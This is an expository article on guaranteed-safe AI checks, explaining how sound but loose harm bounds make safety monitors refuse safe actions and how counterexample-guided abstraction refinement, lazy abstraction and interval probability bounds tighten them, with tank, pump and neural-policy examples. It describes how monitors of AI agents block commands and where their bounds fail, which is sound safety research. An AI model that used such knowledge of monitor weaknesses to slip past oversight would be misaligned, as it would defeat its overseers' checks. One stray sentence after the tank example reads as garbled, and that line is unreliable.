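# Refining a world model only where a loose safety bound decides the verdict

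## Why a safety check refuses safe actions

A safety check calculates an upper bound on the harm a proposed action could cause and allows the action only if that bound is within a stated limit. It runs before the action happens, such as before a pump starts or a software agent sends a file. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already have to meet strict standards of this general kind, and some AI researchers want a comparable check on what advanced AI systems do.

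To compute the bound, the check needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how actions change the world, including what its builders do not know about it. Realistic models are usually too large to search exhaustively, so checks use simpler models that err on the side of caution. The resulting bound is often well above the worst harm that could occur, so the check refuses some actions that would have done no harm. Refinement, which replaces part of the model with a more precise version, lowers the bound, but refining the whole model quickly requires too much computation. Researchers in software verification, optimisation and statistics have therefore looked for ways to refine a model only where the verdict depends on it.

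### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour. The guarantee is built from three components: a world model; a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Nobody has to understand the AI system's internals, which can be as opaque as those of today's neural networks.

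The formal definition shows where caution enters. Given a state of the world and an action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set instead of a single distribution to cover cases where nobody can state the odds, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pairing of an AI policy with a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The verifier may return a range instead of one number, and the system qualifies if the range lies inside a permitted region. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure, one that the true probability never exceeds, at level 9.

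How much detail the world model needs depends on the specification and on where the system operates. A check on a water pump doesn't need to model the stock market. People are harder to leave out, and nobody has a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check the specification against all of them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research goals, with the caveat that they "remain challenging to construct".

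### Erring on one side

Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them. An over-approximation is a simplified model that allows everything the full model allows and perhaps more. In the late 1970s, Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation, a general theory of such approximations for computer programs.

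Let W be the worst harm that the full model allows, B the worst harm that the simplified model allows, and L the limit. Everything possible in the full model is also possible in the simplified one, so W ≤ B. If B ≤ L, then W ≤ L, and the action is safe according to the full model. If B > L, the check refuses the action, even though W may still be within the limit. B is called a sound bound because it is never below W, which means the simplified model cannot cause the check to pass an action that the full model counts as unsafe.

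Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, use the same inequality in a monitor that intercepts an AI agent's commands before they run. The monitor computes an upper bound on the probability that a command breaks a security policy and blocks the command if the bound is too high. Overestimating the risk can make the monitor block commands whose risk is acceptable, but it doesn't itself cause missed violations.

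A sound bound holds only given the model, so it doesn't cover effects that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple correction for a model that may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each of n steps, an action that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the action takes a hundred steps, this lower bound is about 90 percent, even if the proof is perfect.

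### A tank and a pump

A small example shows how a sound bound can make a safety check refuse a safe action. A water tank is connected to a supply whose pressure nobody has measured. The pressure, s, is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The water starts at a height of 40 + 20s centimetres. Inflow adds 3 + 2s centimetres per minute while the pump runs, and outflow removes 1 + 2s centimetres per minute. The proposed action is to run the pump for 10 minutes, and the water must not rise above 85 centimetres.

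The final level is the starting level plus ten minutes of inflow minus ten minutes of outflow:

(40 + 20s) + 10 × [(3 + 2s) − (1 + 2s)] = 60 + 20s

Pressure speeds up the inflow and the outflow equally, so the level rises by 2 centimetres a minute whatever s is. The worst case is s = 1, which gives 80 centimetres. The action is safe, and its margin, the distance between the true worst case and the limit, is 5 centimetres.

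Now suppose the check bounds each quantity separately, as simple checks do. The starting level is at most 60, the inflow at most 5 and the outflow at least 1. The bound on the final level is then 60 + 10 × (5 − 1) = 100 centimetres, and the check refuses the action.

Each of those three bounds is correct and as tight as possible, but together they allow combinations that the real tank never produces. A starting level of 60 and an inflow of 5 both require s = 1, while an outflow of 1 requires s = 0. The simplified model allows all three at once because it ignores the fact that one pressure sets all three quantities. Similarly, if x lies between 0 and 1, a calculation that treats the two terms of x − x as unrelated gives a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

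Simple algebra avoids the mistake in the tank example. But in a model with thousands of linked quantities, tracking every link takes much more computation than bounding each quantity separately.

### Three verdicts

The calculation above failed to show that running the pump is safe, which is different from showing that it is dangerous. A careful check calls an action *proved safe* when a sound upper bound on the harm falls within the limit, and *shown unsafe* when it finds a specific case that the world model allows and that breaks the limit. Otherwise the action is *undecided*.

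If the tank's limit were 75 centimetres, trying s = 1 would show that the action is unsafe, because the water would reach 80. With the limit at 85, the bound of 100 is too loose to prove the action safe, and a search for a pressure that floods the tank never finds one. The verdict stays undecided until someone calculates more carefully. A check that has to answer immediately refuses undecided actions, so its refusals include both actions shown to be dangerous and actions it hasn't finished checking.

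For some problems, the third verdict remains however careful the check is. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper admits a program if it finds checkable evidence of compliance, rejects it if it finds evidence of a violation, and otherwise keeps searching. One rule is that the program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. Running the program long enough will expose any violation, but compliance is harder to establish. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. That program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

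He shows that any sound rulebook of n bits leaves out some compliant program of about n bits. Judging only the first T steps of a program makes every question decidable, but a checker that is always correct must take essentially all T steps on some programs.

This is a worst-case result about programs with unlimited time and memory. In Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction came from adversarial programs, not typical ones. A pump that runs for ten minutes is a much easier case. Enough computation will resolve its undecided verdict, and the practical question is how much is needed.

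### Two reasons for a loose bound

Suppose the pressure in the tank is 0.3, though nobody knows it. The water will rise to 66 centimetres. The worst case the world model allows is 80 centimetres, and the bound from separate ranges is 100. The gap between the outcome and the bound therefore has two parts, 14 centimetres from the outcome to the worst case and 20 from the worst case to the bound.

The gap between 80 and 100 is approximation error introduced by the calculation. More computing can remove it, for instance by cutting the range of s into pieces and bounding each piece. The gap between 66 and 80 is model uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the pressure. Only evidence, such as a gauge reading, can reduce it.

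Which gap matters depends on the limit:

| Limit (cm) | Verdict using the bound of 100 | What would let the action pass |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | Proved safe | Nothing more; the crude bound is good enough |
| 85 | Undecided, so refused | A tighter calculation, which gives 80 |
| 75 | Undecided, so refused | Evidence that s is at most 0.75, plus a tighter calculation |
| 65 | Undecided, so refused | Nothing; the water really does reach 66 |

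The action in the row for 75 centimetres needs both remedies to pass. If a gauge shows that s is at most 0.75, the exact worst case falls to 75 and the action just passes. A check that still bounds each quantity separately gets 55 + 10 × (4.5 − 1) = 90 and refuses the action.

Both gaps turn up in the work on AI agents. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe an agent that removes sensitive data from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to an outsider. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is 27.2 percent. If nobody knows how they are related, the worst case is 30 percent, which occurs when the tool fails only if the first file is sensitive and the second is not. A firm that blocks anything with a worst case of 30 percent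 or above would block this transfer. Because 30 percent is the exact worst case, the excess over 27.2 percent is entirely due to model uncertainty if the events are in fact independent.

The gap between the bound and the actual risk can grow very large. If a hundred files are merged, each with a 1 percent chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is about 63 percent if the files are independent, but 100 percent in the worst case over all possible relationships. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that their method's main limitation is that the bound can rise to 1.0 on long runs that combine many inputs, even when every individual risk is tiny. They consider this inherent in making no assumptions about how the risks are related.

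Their experiments also isolate approximation error, because they judged each monitor against the exact worst case. They ran an earlier tool, Praline, with a 15-second time limit, and on several tasks its solver ran out of time and fell back on loose bounds. On a benchmark of shell commands, Praline caught every violation, but between 2% and 3% of the actions it blocked would have passed the exact calculation. Their own method, a relaxation of the exact problem that takes less compute, blocked no actions needlessly on that benchmark. These are small numbers from short tasks, since the exact calculation was feasible only for those.

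Outside computing, nuclear regulators can let a plant run at higher power if it measures that power more precisely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor up to a stated power level. Analysts use the reactor's power to predict whether it would shut down safely in an accident, so uncertainty about the power lowers the level the NRC will allow. Plants calculate power from the flow of feedwater, and those that install more precise flow meters can obtain an increase of up to 2 percent, according to the NRC's *Types of Power Uprates*. Power Magazine reported one such increase at Duke Energy's Catawba plant, from 1,167 to 1,187 megawatts.

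In AI safety, the laws that govern the world may also be uncertain. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that weights each of a set of theories about the world by how well it fits the data, then bounds the probability of harm using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets how plausible a theory must be to count. If α is small enough and the true theory was among the candidates from the start, the true theory remains plausible with high probability, and the bound then holds.

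One experiment tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that explodes, ending the game, if a payout exceeds a threshold. With α near 0, the set of theories was large and the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions and winnings were both rare. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the machine exploded often. There were at most 1,024 theories, few enough to enumerate, so errors in the calculation probably didn't cause the excess caution.

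Bengio and colleagues list overcaution and approximation error as separate open problems. Their approximation error is also worse than the tank's, because a neural network may estimate the bound too low, and the estimate is then no longer a sound bound.

### Where to spend the effort

The main methods for tightening a bound reduce either approximation error or model uncertainty. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which uses false alarms to guide refinement, and branch and bound, which splits a region into pieces, both reduce approximation error. Choosing experiments by value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding, reduces model uncertainty. None of these methods would be needed if uniform refinement were feasible. But cutting ten uncertain quantities into ten pieces each produces ten billion combinations, and a check would have to bound all of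 them to judge a single action. Solko-Breslin and colleagues faced the same exponential growth. Their exact calculation doubles in size with every fact the monitor tracks, and they left tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules out of the agent benchmarks.

The tank example suggests that most of that work may be unnecessary. The crude model dropped the links between three quantities, but the check needs only one of those links, the dependence of inflow and outflow on the same pressure. With that link restored, the calculated rise is exactly 2 centimetres a minute and the bound becomes 60 + 20 = 80. The check can still treat the starting level as unrelated to everything else, because that does not affect the verdict.

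I chose the tank's numbers, or rather anyone could choose them, to make this work.

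## Learning from false alarms: counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

The tank's false alarm came from one missing link, between inflow and outflow, and the repair was easy to see because the whole model fits on a few lines. A model with billions of states needs a procedure that finds the missing link automatically. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) searches a simplified model for a path to harm, then tries to follow that path in the full model. If the full model doesn't allow the whole path, the step where it fails shows which part of the simplified model is too crude.

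*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) gave the method its standard form, after a preliminary version in 2000. Model checking automatically searches every state a system can reach, where a state is one complete setting of the system's variables. Hardware designers use it to look for errors in chips. The number of states can double with every one-bit memory element, so a design with 500 of them can have 2⁵⁰⁰ states. Engineers coped by simplifying designs by hand before checking them, which takes skill and time.

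Robert Kurshan's localization reduction, an earlier automatic method, started with the few components closest to the property under test and added others after each false alarm. It could only include a variable completely or leave it out. The method of Clarke and colleagues can also keep partial information about variables, such as whether x is smaller than y, without recording either value.

### The loop

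The procedure needs a full model, the states in which the system may start and the states that count as harm. It then works as follows:

1. Sort the states into groups, keeping unsafe states apart from safe ones. Draw an arrow from one group to another if at least one state in the first can move to at least one state in the second.
2. Search for a path of arrows from a starting group to an unsafe group. If there is none, the verdict is *proved safe* and the procedure stops.
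3. If there is a path, replay it in the full model. Begin with the real starting states in the first group, follow their moves, keep only the states that land in the second group, and continue along the path. If any state survives to the end, the verdict is *shown unsafe*.
4. If no state survives, find the last group that the replay reached. The states it reached there have no move to the next group on the path, but some other state in the same group does.
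5. Split that group so that these two sorts of state are apart, and return to step 2.

The arrow rule in step 1 makes the grouped model an over-approximation, meaning that every real sequence of moves has a matching path of arrows. Some paths of arrows match no real sequence, because a path can enter a group at one state and leave it from another, as if the system had jumped between them. A path to harm that depends on such a jump is a spurious counterexample.

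The replay computes sets of states in the full model, but only along one path. Let S₁ be the starting states in the path's first group, and let Sᵢ₊₁ be the states in group i+1 that some state in Sᵢ can reach in one move. Clarke and colleagues prove that the path is real exactly if none of these sets is empty.

A false alarm can also be an endless loop. Suppose a traffic light must always turn red again, and the simplified model merges green and yellow into a single group, "go". Because green moves to yellow, "go" has an arrow to itself, and the simplified light can stay on "go" forever. Clarke and colleagues show that replaying such a loop a limited number of times is enough to check whether it is a false alarm. The number depends on the size of the smallest group in the loop.

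### A model with 1,000 states

Suppose a system has 1,000 states and starts in state 1. State 1 moves to 2, 2 moves to 3, 3 moves to 6, and 4 moves to 5, which is unsafe. States 6 to 1,000 move only among themselves, so the system never reaches state 5 and is safe.

The search starts with five groups: {1}, {2, 4}, {3}, {5} and {6 to 1000}. It finds the path {1}, {2, 4}, {5}. The replay goes from state 1 to state 2 and stops there, because state 2 moves only to 3. The arrow to {5} came from state 4, which the system never reaches. Splitting {2, 4} into {2} and {4} gives six groups. No arrow now leads into {4}, so no path from {1} leads to {5}, and the proof is complete.

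An exhaustive search of the full model could have visited 998 states. The proof with six groups treats 995 of them as a single unit, and it would not change if the transitions among those 995 were different.

### Choosing where to split

Those five starting groups were convenient. Someone who knew nothing about the system would more naturally start with two groups, {5} and the other 999 states. The search then finds a path from the large group to {5}, and the replay stops immediately because state 1 has no move to 5.

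When a replay fails in a group, Clarke and colleagues sort that group's states into three kinds. *Dead-end* states are those the replay reached, here only state 1. *Bad* states have a move to the next group on the path, here only state 4. The remaining 997 states are *irrelevant*. A split has to separate dead-end states from bad ones, but the irrelevant states can go on either side.

If the irrelevant states stay with the dead-end state, the new groups are {4} and a group of 998 states whose moves all stay within the group. The proof then finishes after one split, with three groups. If the irrelevant states stay with the bad state instead, only state 1 splits off. The next false path runs from {1} through the large group to {5}, its replay reaches state 2, and state 2 splits off. States 3 and 6 then split off in turn. If states 6 to 1000 form a chain, each moving to the next, every round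 removes one more state from the large group. The procedure ends after 998 splits, with each of the 1,000 states in its own group.

So the same loop on the same model can finish almost at once or refine everything, depending on where it puts states that had nothing to do with the false alarm. Clarke and colleagues report good results on real designs with a tool that groups these irrelevant states with the bad ones. Grouping them with the dead-end states isn't better in general, because it would be slower if the system could reach only a few states and a long chain of unreachable states led to harm.

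Practical tools can't list the members of each group one by one, so they describe groups by predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on the variables. Two states belong to the same group if they give the same answer to every predicate. Clarke and colleagues take the first predicates from the text of the program. In one of their examples, x and y each range from 0 to 2, and the program tests whether x = y, whether x < y and whether y = 2. These tests sort the nine combinations of x and y into five groups.

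When their tool splits a group, it divides the values of each variable (or of each cluster of related variables) separately, so a cut that separates one pair of states also separates others. In their example, with two variables of three values each, one way of separating the dead-end states from the bad ones produces six groups, and another produces four. Finding the split with the fewest groups is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes from the irrelevant states, which can be grouped with either side. Because of them, value 3 may be able to share a group with 4, and 4 with 5, although 3 and 5 have to be apart. Sorting values into the fewest compatible sets is then as hard as dividing a crowd into the fewest circles in which everyone knows everyone else. Without irrelevant states there is a single best split, and a fast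 algorithm finds it.

Even choosing the smallest split in each round would not guarantee a small proof. In the 1,000-state model, both choices split the large group in two, but one led to three groups and the other to 1,000.

Software tools often find predicates by interpolation, which splits the false path into an earlier and a later part. An interpolant is a condition that follows from the earlier part, contradicts the later part, and mentions only quantities that appear in both. The logician William Craig proved in 1957 that an interpolant exists whenever two statements in first-order logic contradict each other.

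In the tank example, the earlier part of the path has a single pressure between 0 and 1 setting the starting level, the inflow and the outflow. In the later part, ten minutes of pumping takes the water above 85 centimetres. One interpolant is "the starting level is at most 60, and inflow exceeds outflow by at most 2". It doesn't mention pressure, but it keeps the link between inflow and outflow that the crude calculation dropped. Many other conditions are also interpolants, and the speed of the proof depends on which one the tool produces.

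### Different precision in different places

Tracking every predicate at every line of a program takes a lot of computation. Twenty predicates allow about a million combinations of true and false values (2²⁰), and a tool that tracks them all may have to consider that many at each line. But most predicates matter only in a short stretch of the program. If a program takes a lock, writes to a device and releases the lock, whether it holds the lock matters between taking and releasing it, and perhaps nowhere else.

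Lazy abstraction, which Henzinger, Jhala, Majumdar and Sutre introduced in 2002, tracks different predicates in different parts of a program. Their tool, BLAST, builds a tree of the groups of states that the program can reach, starting from its first line. When a replay fails, BLAST finds the point on the path from which the remaining steps are impossible and adds new predicates only to the part of the tree below that point. The rest of the tree keeps its old precision, and BLAST doesn't have to search it again. If only four of twenty predicates matter at a given line, BLAST has at most 16 combinations of true and false to consider there.

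Interpolation suits this approach because cutting the false path at each line yields a separate condition for that line. In 2004, BLAST's developers reported that this combination let them check C programs of more than 130,000 lines, which had not been possible with methods that spread predicates more widely. Microsoft's SLAM project used the same kind of loop to check Windows device drivers. Jhala and Majumdar survey the field in *Software Model Checking* (2009).

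These successes involve questions that suit the method. A typical rule for a driver is that it must never take a lock it already holds. A driver may have thousands of variables, but few of them affect the lock, so a proof can ignore most of the program.

### When the loop ends

On a model with finitely many states, refinement always ends, because every split adds at least one group and there can't be more groups than states. Clarke and colleagues prove that their method eventually reaches the right verdict for any property whose violations take the form of a path or a loop. With 2⁵⁰⁰ states, though, this could take too long to be practical.

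Programs with unlimited memory have no such limit. Suppose a program sets x and y to 0 and adds 1 to both, as many times as its user likes. It then subtracts 1 from both until x is 0, and does harm if y is not 0. The program is safe because x and y are always equal. But refinement may add the predicates x = 1 and y = 1 after a false path with one round of adding, then x = 2 and y = 2 after the next false path, and so on forever. The predicate x = y would finish the proof. Better ways of choosing predicates help in such cases, but no method can settle every program, as Pérez-Acle's program about Goldbach's conjecture illustrates.

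Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. Suppose the limit for the tank is 80 centimetres, so that the pump is safe with no margin. If the check cuts the pressure range into pieces of width w and bounds inflow and outflow separately in each, the worst piece gives a bound of 80 + 20w centimetres. This is above 80 however small the pieces are, so the loop never ends. The predicate that links inflow to outflow gives a bound of 80 immediately.

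### Harm that no single path shows

The loop learns from paths, so it can handle only harms that appear in a path. Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, show that this isn't enough for a small controller that extends and retracts an aircraft's landing gear. If the aircraft loses power in flight while the gear is up, the controller restarts in its initial state with the lever still set to "retract". It then enters a set of states from which it can't extend the gear unless someone switches it off and on.

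The requirement here is that the gear can still be extended from every state the system can reach. A single path can't refute this, because the gear may stay up on that path only because the pilot left the lever alone. A violation is a reachable state from which no continuation extends the gear. Over-approximation can also wrongly pass a stuck controller, because it adds moves that the real system lacks, and one of these may appear to let the gear extend.

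Onderka and Ratschan use a different kind of refinement, in which each statement about a group can be true, false or unknown, and the method adds detail when the result is unknown. Their version splits inputs, such as the position of the lever at a given moment, whereas earlier versions split states. In the landing gear example, splitting only the first input exposes the fault, while splitting states takes several rounds. They built a tool for machine code and used it to find a real bug of this type, which inspired the example.

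### How well it works on hardware

Clarke and colleagues tested their method on seven designs, four public and three industrial, against the same model checker using a standard simplification, which removes variables that cannot influence the property. Their method was faster on all seven, by factors from about 1.2 to about 41, and the gains were largest on the industrial designs.

Clarke and colleagues' largest test was a multimedia processor that Fujitsu was developing, with about 500 one-bit memory elements. Two leading model checkers failed on it. Their tool simplified 144 of the processor's roughly 350 variables, needed only three refinements, and exposed an error that nobody had found before.

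The developers had already simplified the design by hand, leaving out three units of the processor that didn't affect the data transfers under test, which brought it to about 4,000 registers. Fujitsu's engineers then removed the circuits that carry the data, leaving about 500. The three refinements therefore show how little detail the automatic method had to add to a model that experts had already cut down to the relevant parts. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform on the whole chip.

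### When a neural network chooses the actions

An AI policy maps each state to an action. When a neural network computes the policy, even a single step is hard to analyse, unlike a circuit's next step, which follows from rules that a tool can read. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) extended the refinement loop to such policies in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*.

Their world models are planning puzzles with whole-number variables. In one, a policy stacks blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In another, it slides numbered tiles and must avoid certain arrangements. In a third, it drives a truck with packages across a bridge of limited capacity. Some block and tile moves may fail, and the check allows for both outcomes. The network scores each action, and the policy takes the one with the highest score.

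There is now an arrow from one group to another only if, in some state of the first, the network selects an action that leads to the second. To check this, a solver has to search all the states in the first group, but each search involves only one decision. The main alternative, bounded model checking, looks for unsafe sequences of a given length and needs a copy of the network for every step, so the problems it gives the solver grow quickly with the sequence length.

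Neural policies add another source of false paths. Suppose the 1,000-state model has an extra action that leads from states 2 and 4 to state 5, and the network selects it in state 4 but never in state 2. If 2 and 4 share a group, the path {1}, {2, 4}, {5} appears again. This time the last move is possible from state 2, and the path is false only because the policy doesn't choose that move there.

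The ideal split would follow the boundary between states where the network selects the action and states where it doesn't. Vinzent and colleagues leave describing that boundary to future work and use two simpler substitutes:

- *Concretization exclusion* adds predicates that separate the state the replay reached from every other state.
- *Witness splitting* finds a state in the same group where the network does select the action, and separates the two. If the replay reached x = 3 and y = 7, and the network selects the action at x = 5 and y = 7, the new predicate is x < 5.

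Their replay tries only one concrete version of the path, although the path may have many, because testing all versions at once would again need a copy of the network for every step. A real danger can therefore look like a false alarm for a while. But every round still separates at least two states that shared a group, and the models are finite, so Vinzent and colleagues proved that the loop always reaches the right verdict.

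They tested nine problems, each with networks of three sizes, with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. Of the 27 cases, the method proved 14 safe, showed 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided. The times below are for witness splitting on policies trained to stack blocks without regard to the cost of moves. Each network has two hidden layers.

| Blocks | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
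|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 seconds | 13 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 6 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 8 | 8.1 hours | Undecided after 12 hours | Undecided after 12 hours |

Going from four blocks to eight multiplied the time for the smallest network by more than 3,000, while the number of predicates rose only from 19 to 64. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, though two sliding-tile proofs used 123 and 128. Each of those proofs took more than 11 hours. The networks are tiny by current standards, and the puzzles are small too.

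Still, an existing model checker did much worse at proving safety. Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a leading general-purpose tool, and ran several of its algorithms. None of them proved any policy safe, including two that run their own refinement loop. On three of the six unsafe policies, at least one nuXmv algorithm was faster.

Adding predicates can make the check faster, up to a point. In a 2022 version of the method, which used predicates supplied by hand, the running time first fell and then rose as the number of predicates grew. With few predicates, the groups are large, so each question about the network covers a wide range of inputs and takes long to answer. Adding more predicates makes the number of groups grow very quickly. The 2023 version starts with no predicates, so it has to go through the slow early stage and needs a good way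 to find false paths quickly. When it first explored the groups that most resemble the unsafe condition, it solved seven cases that it couldn't solve otherwise.

In one sliding-tile proof, 14 of the 72 refinement rounds dealt with false paths caused by the policy network, and the rest dealt with ordinary jumps between states. In the truck problem, 20 of the 22 rounds were due to the policy.

The method also needs access to the network's internals and a formal model of the task. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) raised both objections to the 2022 version, along with a third that automating the choice of predicates has since removed.

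### Work since 2023

Several later papers extend the method to more kinds of policies and problems. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looks for predicates suited to the particular policy. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* replaces the neural network with a collection of decision trees and allows continuous variables. Its new tests include a robot and a planning problem at Airbus, in which aircraft parts move between transport planes and a factory. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann) extends the loop to probability bounds.

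Other researchers apply a similar loop to the network's neurons. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) starts with a loose description of them. If no input leads to harm under that description, that part of the problem is finished. Otherwise, the method runs the real network on the harmful input to check whether it actually causes harm. If it doesn't, the method switches to an exact description only for neurons whose true behavior the false example violated, which rules out that example, and tries again. As with states, the hope is that most neurons can keep the loose description.

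In the worst case, the number of refinements can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and nobody has found a way to avoid this. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) lets a verifier give graded answers, so that it can accept some tolerable errors without resolving every detail. This may reduce the number of refinements in practice.

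The gap is widest for behaviour over many steps. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find that the most mature tools judge one decision at a time and so cannot detect harm that builds up over a sequence of decisions. Methods that follow the policy and its environment together can detect it, but in a standard approach of this kind the over-approximation gets looser with every step, and tightening it requires splitting the set of possible states into more and more pieces.

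## Refinement when the bound is a probability

Many actions carry some chance of harm, so a safety limit often has the form "harm with probability at most p". The refinement loop stops as soon as it finds one real path to harm, but a single path is usually too unlikely to exceed such a limit. Suppose a pump has a 0.1 percent chance of bursting a pipe in each minute it runs, and the limit on a burst is 5 percent. The path on which the pipe bursts in the first minute is real, but its probability is only 0.1 percent. To show that a long run is unsafe, a check has to add up the probabilities of the paths on which the pipe bursts in minute 1, minute 2 and so on until the total passes 5 percent, which takes 52 paths.

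### What counts as a counterexample

The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP). Each state has one or more actions, and each action assigns a probability to every possible next state. If every state has only one action, the model is a Markov chain. Actions can also represent events with no assigned probability, such as which of two requests arrives first. An adversary is a rule that settles every choice of action, and the worst-case probability of harm is the highest that any adversary produces.

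If two states in a group have different transition probabilities, the grouped model allows a choice of either set, so it still over-approximates the original model. If its worst-case probability exceeds the bound p, the next step is to check whether the original model also exceeds p.

The simplest counterexample is an adversary, a starting state and a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than p. In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues published an extension of their neural-policy method to probabilities. It relies on an earlier proof that a finite set of paths is always enough. But the set can be very large. With a limit of 50 percent, the pump needs 693 paths, even though a model with two states, "running" and "burst", contains the same information.

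*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) uses small models of this kind as counterexamples. It covers a broad class of safety properties, in which one probability limit can appear inside another. It shows that sets of paths, tree-shaped models and Markov chains are each insufficient as counterexamples for some violations of these properties. Each counterexample is instead a small MDP that violates the property, with a record of which group each of its states represents. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm finds one from which nothing more can be removed. The loop then checks whether the full model can match the small MDP's behavior while staying inside the recorded groups, and refines the grouping if it can't. Chadha and Viswanathan describe their main contribution as clarifying the concepts,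 so the evidence on savings comes from later work.

A probability limit can also cause a new kind of false alarm. Suppose a starting group contains states a and b, the limit is 5 percent, and the check finds two paths to harm with a probability of 3 percent each. Both paths are real, but one starts from a and the other from b. The grouped model adds them to get 6 percent, although neither state has more than a 3 percent chance of harm. Splitting the starting group fixes this.

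### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

When a cell covers a continuous range of conditions, probabilities vary within it. If a cell holds all water levels between 60 and 65 centimetres, the chance of an overflow in the next minute might be 1 percent at 60 centimetres and 3 percent at 65. An interval Markov chain records the range, 1 to 3 percent, instead of a single probability, and an interval MDP does the same for each action. Ranges can also come from a shortage of data, and experiments can narrow those.

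The upper bound on the probability of harm, U, is 1 for harmful states and 0 for states from which harm is impossible. For any other state s with one action,

U(s) = the largest possible value of Σ p(s′) × U(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, each p(s′) stays within its range, and the probabilities add up to 1. The largest value is easy to find. Give every next state its lowest allowed probability, then hand out the rest, filling up the most dangerous next state first. Repeating this for all states, round after round, brings the values closer and closer to the answer. If a state has several actions, U takes the worst of them. In a Markov chain the lower bound, L, comes from the same procedure with the least dangerous states filled first.

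The values for U approach the answer from below, so a calculation that stops too soon returns an unsound bound, slightly under the true one. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026), in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*, present a prototype that stops when the values change by less than one in a million, and they plan to replace this step with a sound version.

If U is at most p, the action is proved safe, and if L is above p, it is shown unsafe. Otherwise it is undecided, and the check has to choose a cell to refine.

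### One range that decides the verdict

Suppose that when a pump starts, the flow either settles or surges. The chance of a surge is between 2 and 5 percent. The pipe bursts with a probability between 10 and 50 percent in a surge, and between 0 and 4 percent in steady flow. The limit on the overall probability of a burst is 4 percent.

For the upper bound, a surge is the more dangerous outcome, so it gets its full 5 percent:

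U = 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.025 + 0.038 = 6.3 percent

The lower bound is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.2 percent, so the action is undecided. By far the widest range is the chance of a burst in a surge, which spans 40 percentage points. But narrowing it doesn't help, even with the most favourable result:

| Range | Replaced by | New upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a surge, 2–5% | 2% | 4.92% | Undecided |
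| Burst in a surge, 10–50% | 10% | 4.30% | Undecided |
| Both of these | 2% and 10% | 4.12% | Undecided |
| Burst in steady flow, 0–4% | 0–1% | 3.45% | Proved safe |

The steady range is only 4 points wide, but the run ends there at least 95 percent of the time. Multiplying each width by the worst-case probability of reaching the cell gives 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 points for steady flow and 0.05 × 40 = 2 points for a surge. If splitting the steady cell by flow rate shows that this run reaches only flows with a burst chance of at most 1 percent, the proof is complete without any study of surges.

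With a limit of 5 percent, any one of the four changes in the table would have been enough. With a limit of 2 percent, improving only the steady range could never be enough, because surges alone contribute 2.5 points to the upper bound.

### Choosing cells by the gap between the bounds

The older way to analyse a continuous system was to lay a fine grid over all its states. Some methods use only general facts, such as how quickly the system's behaviour can vary, to calculate in advance how fine the grid must be to guarantee a given accuracy for every state and a whole class of properties. This grid is often much finer than a particular question needs.

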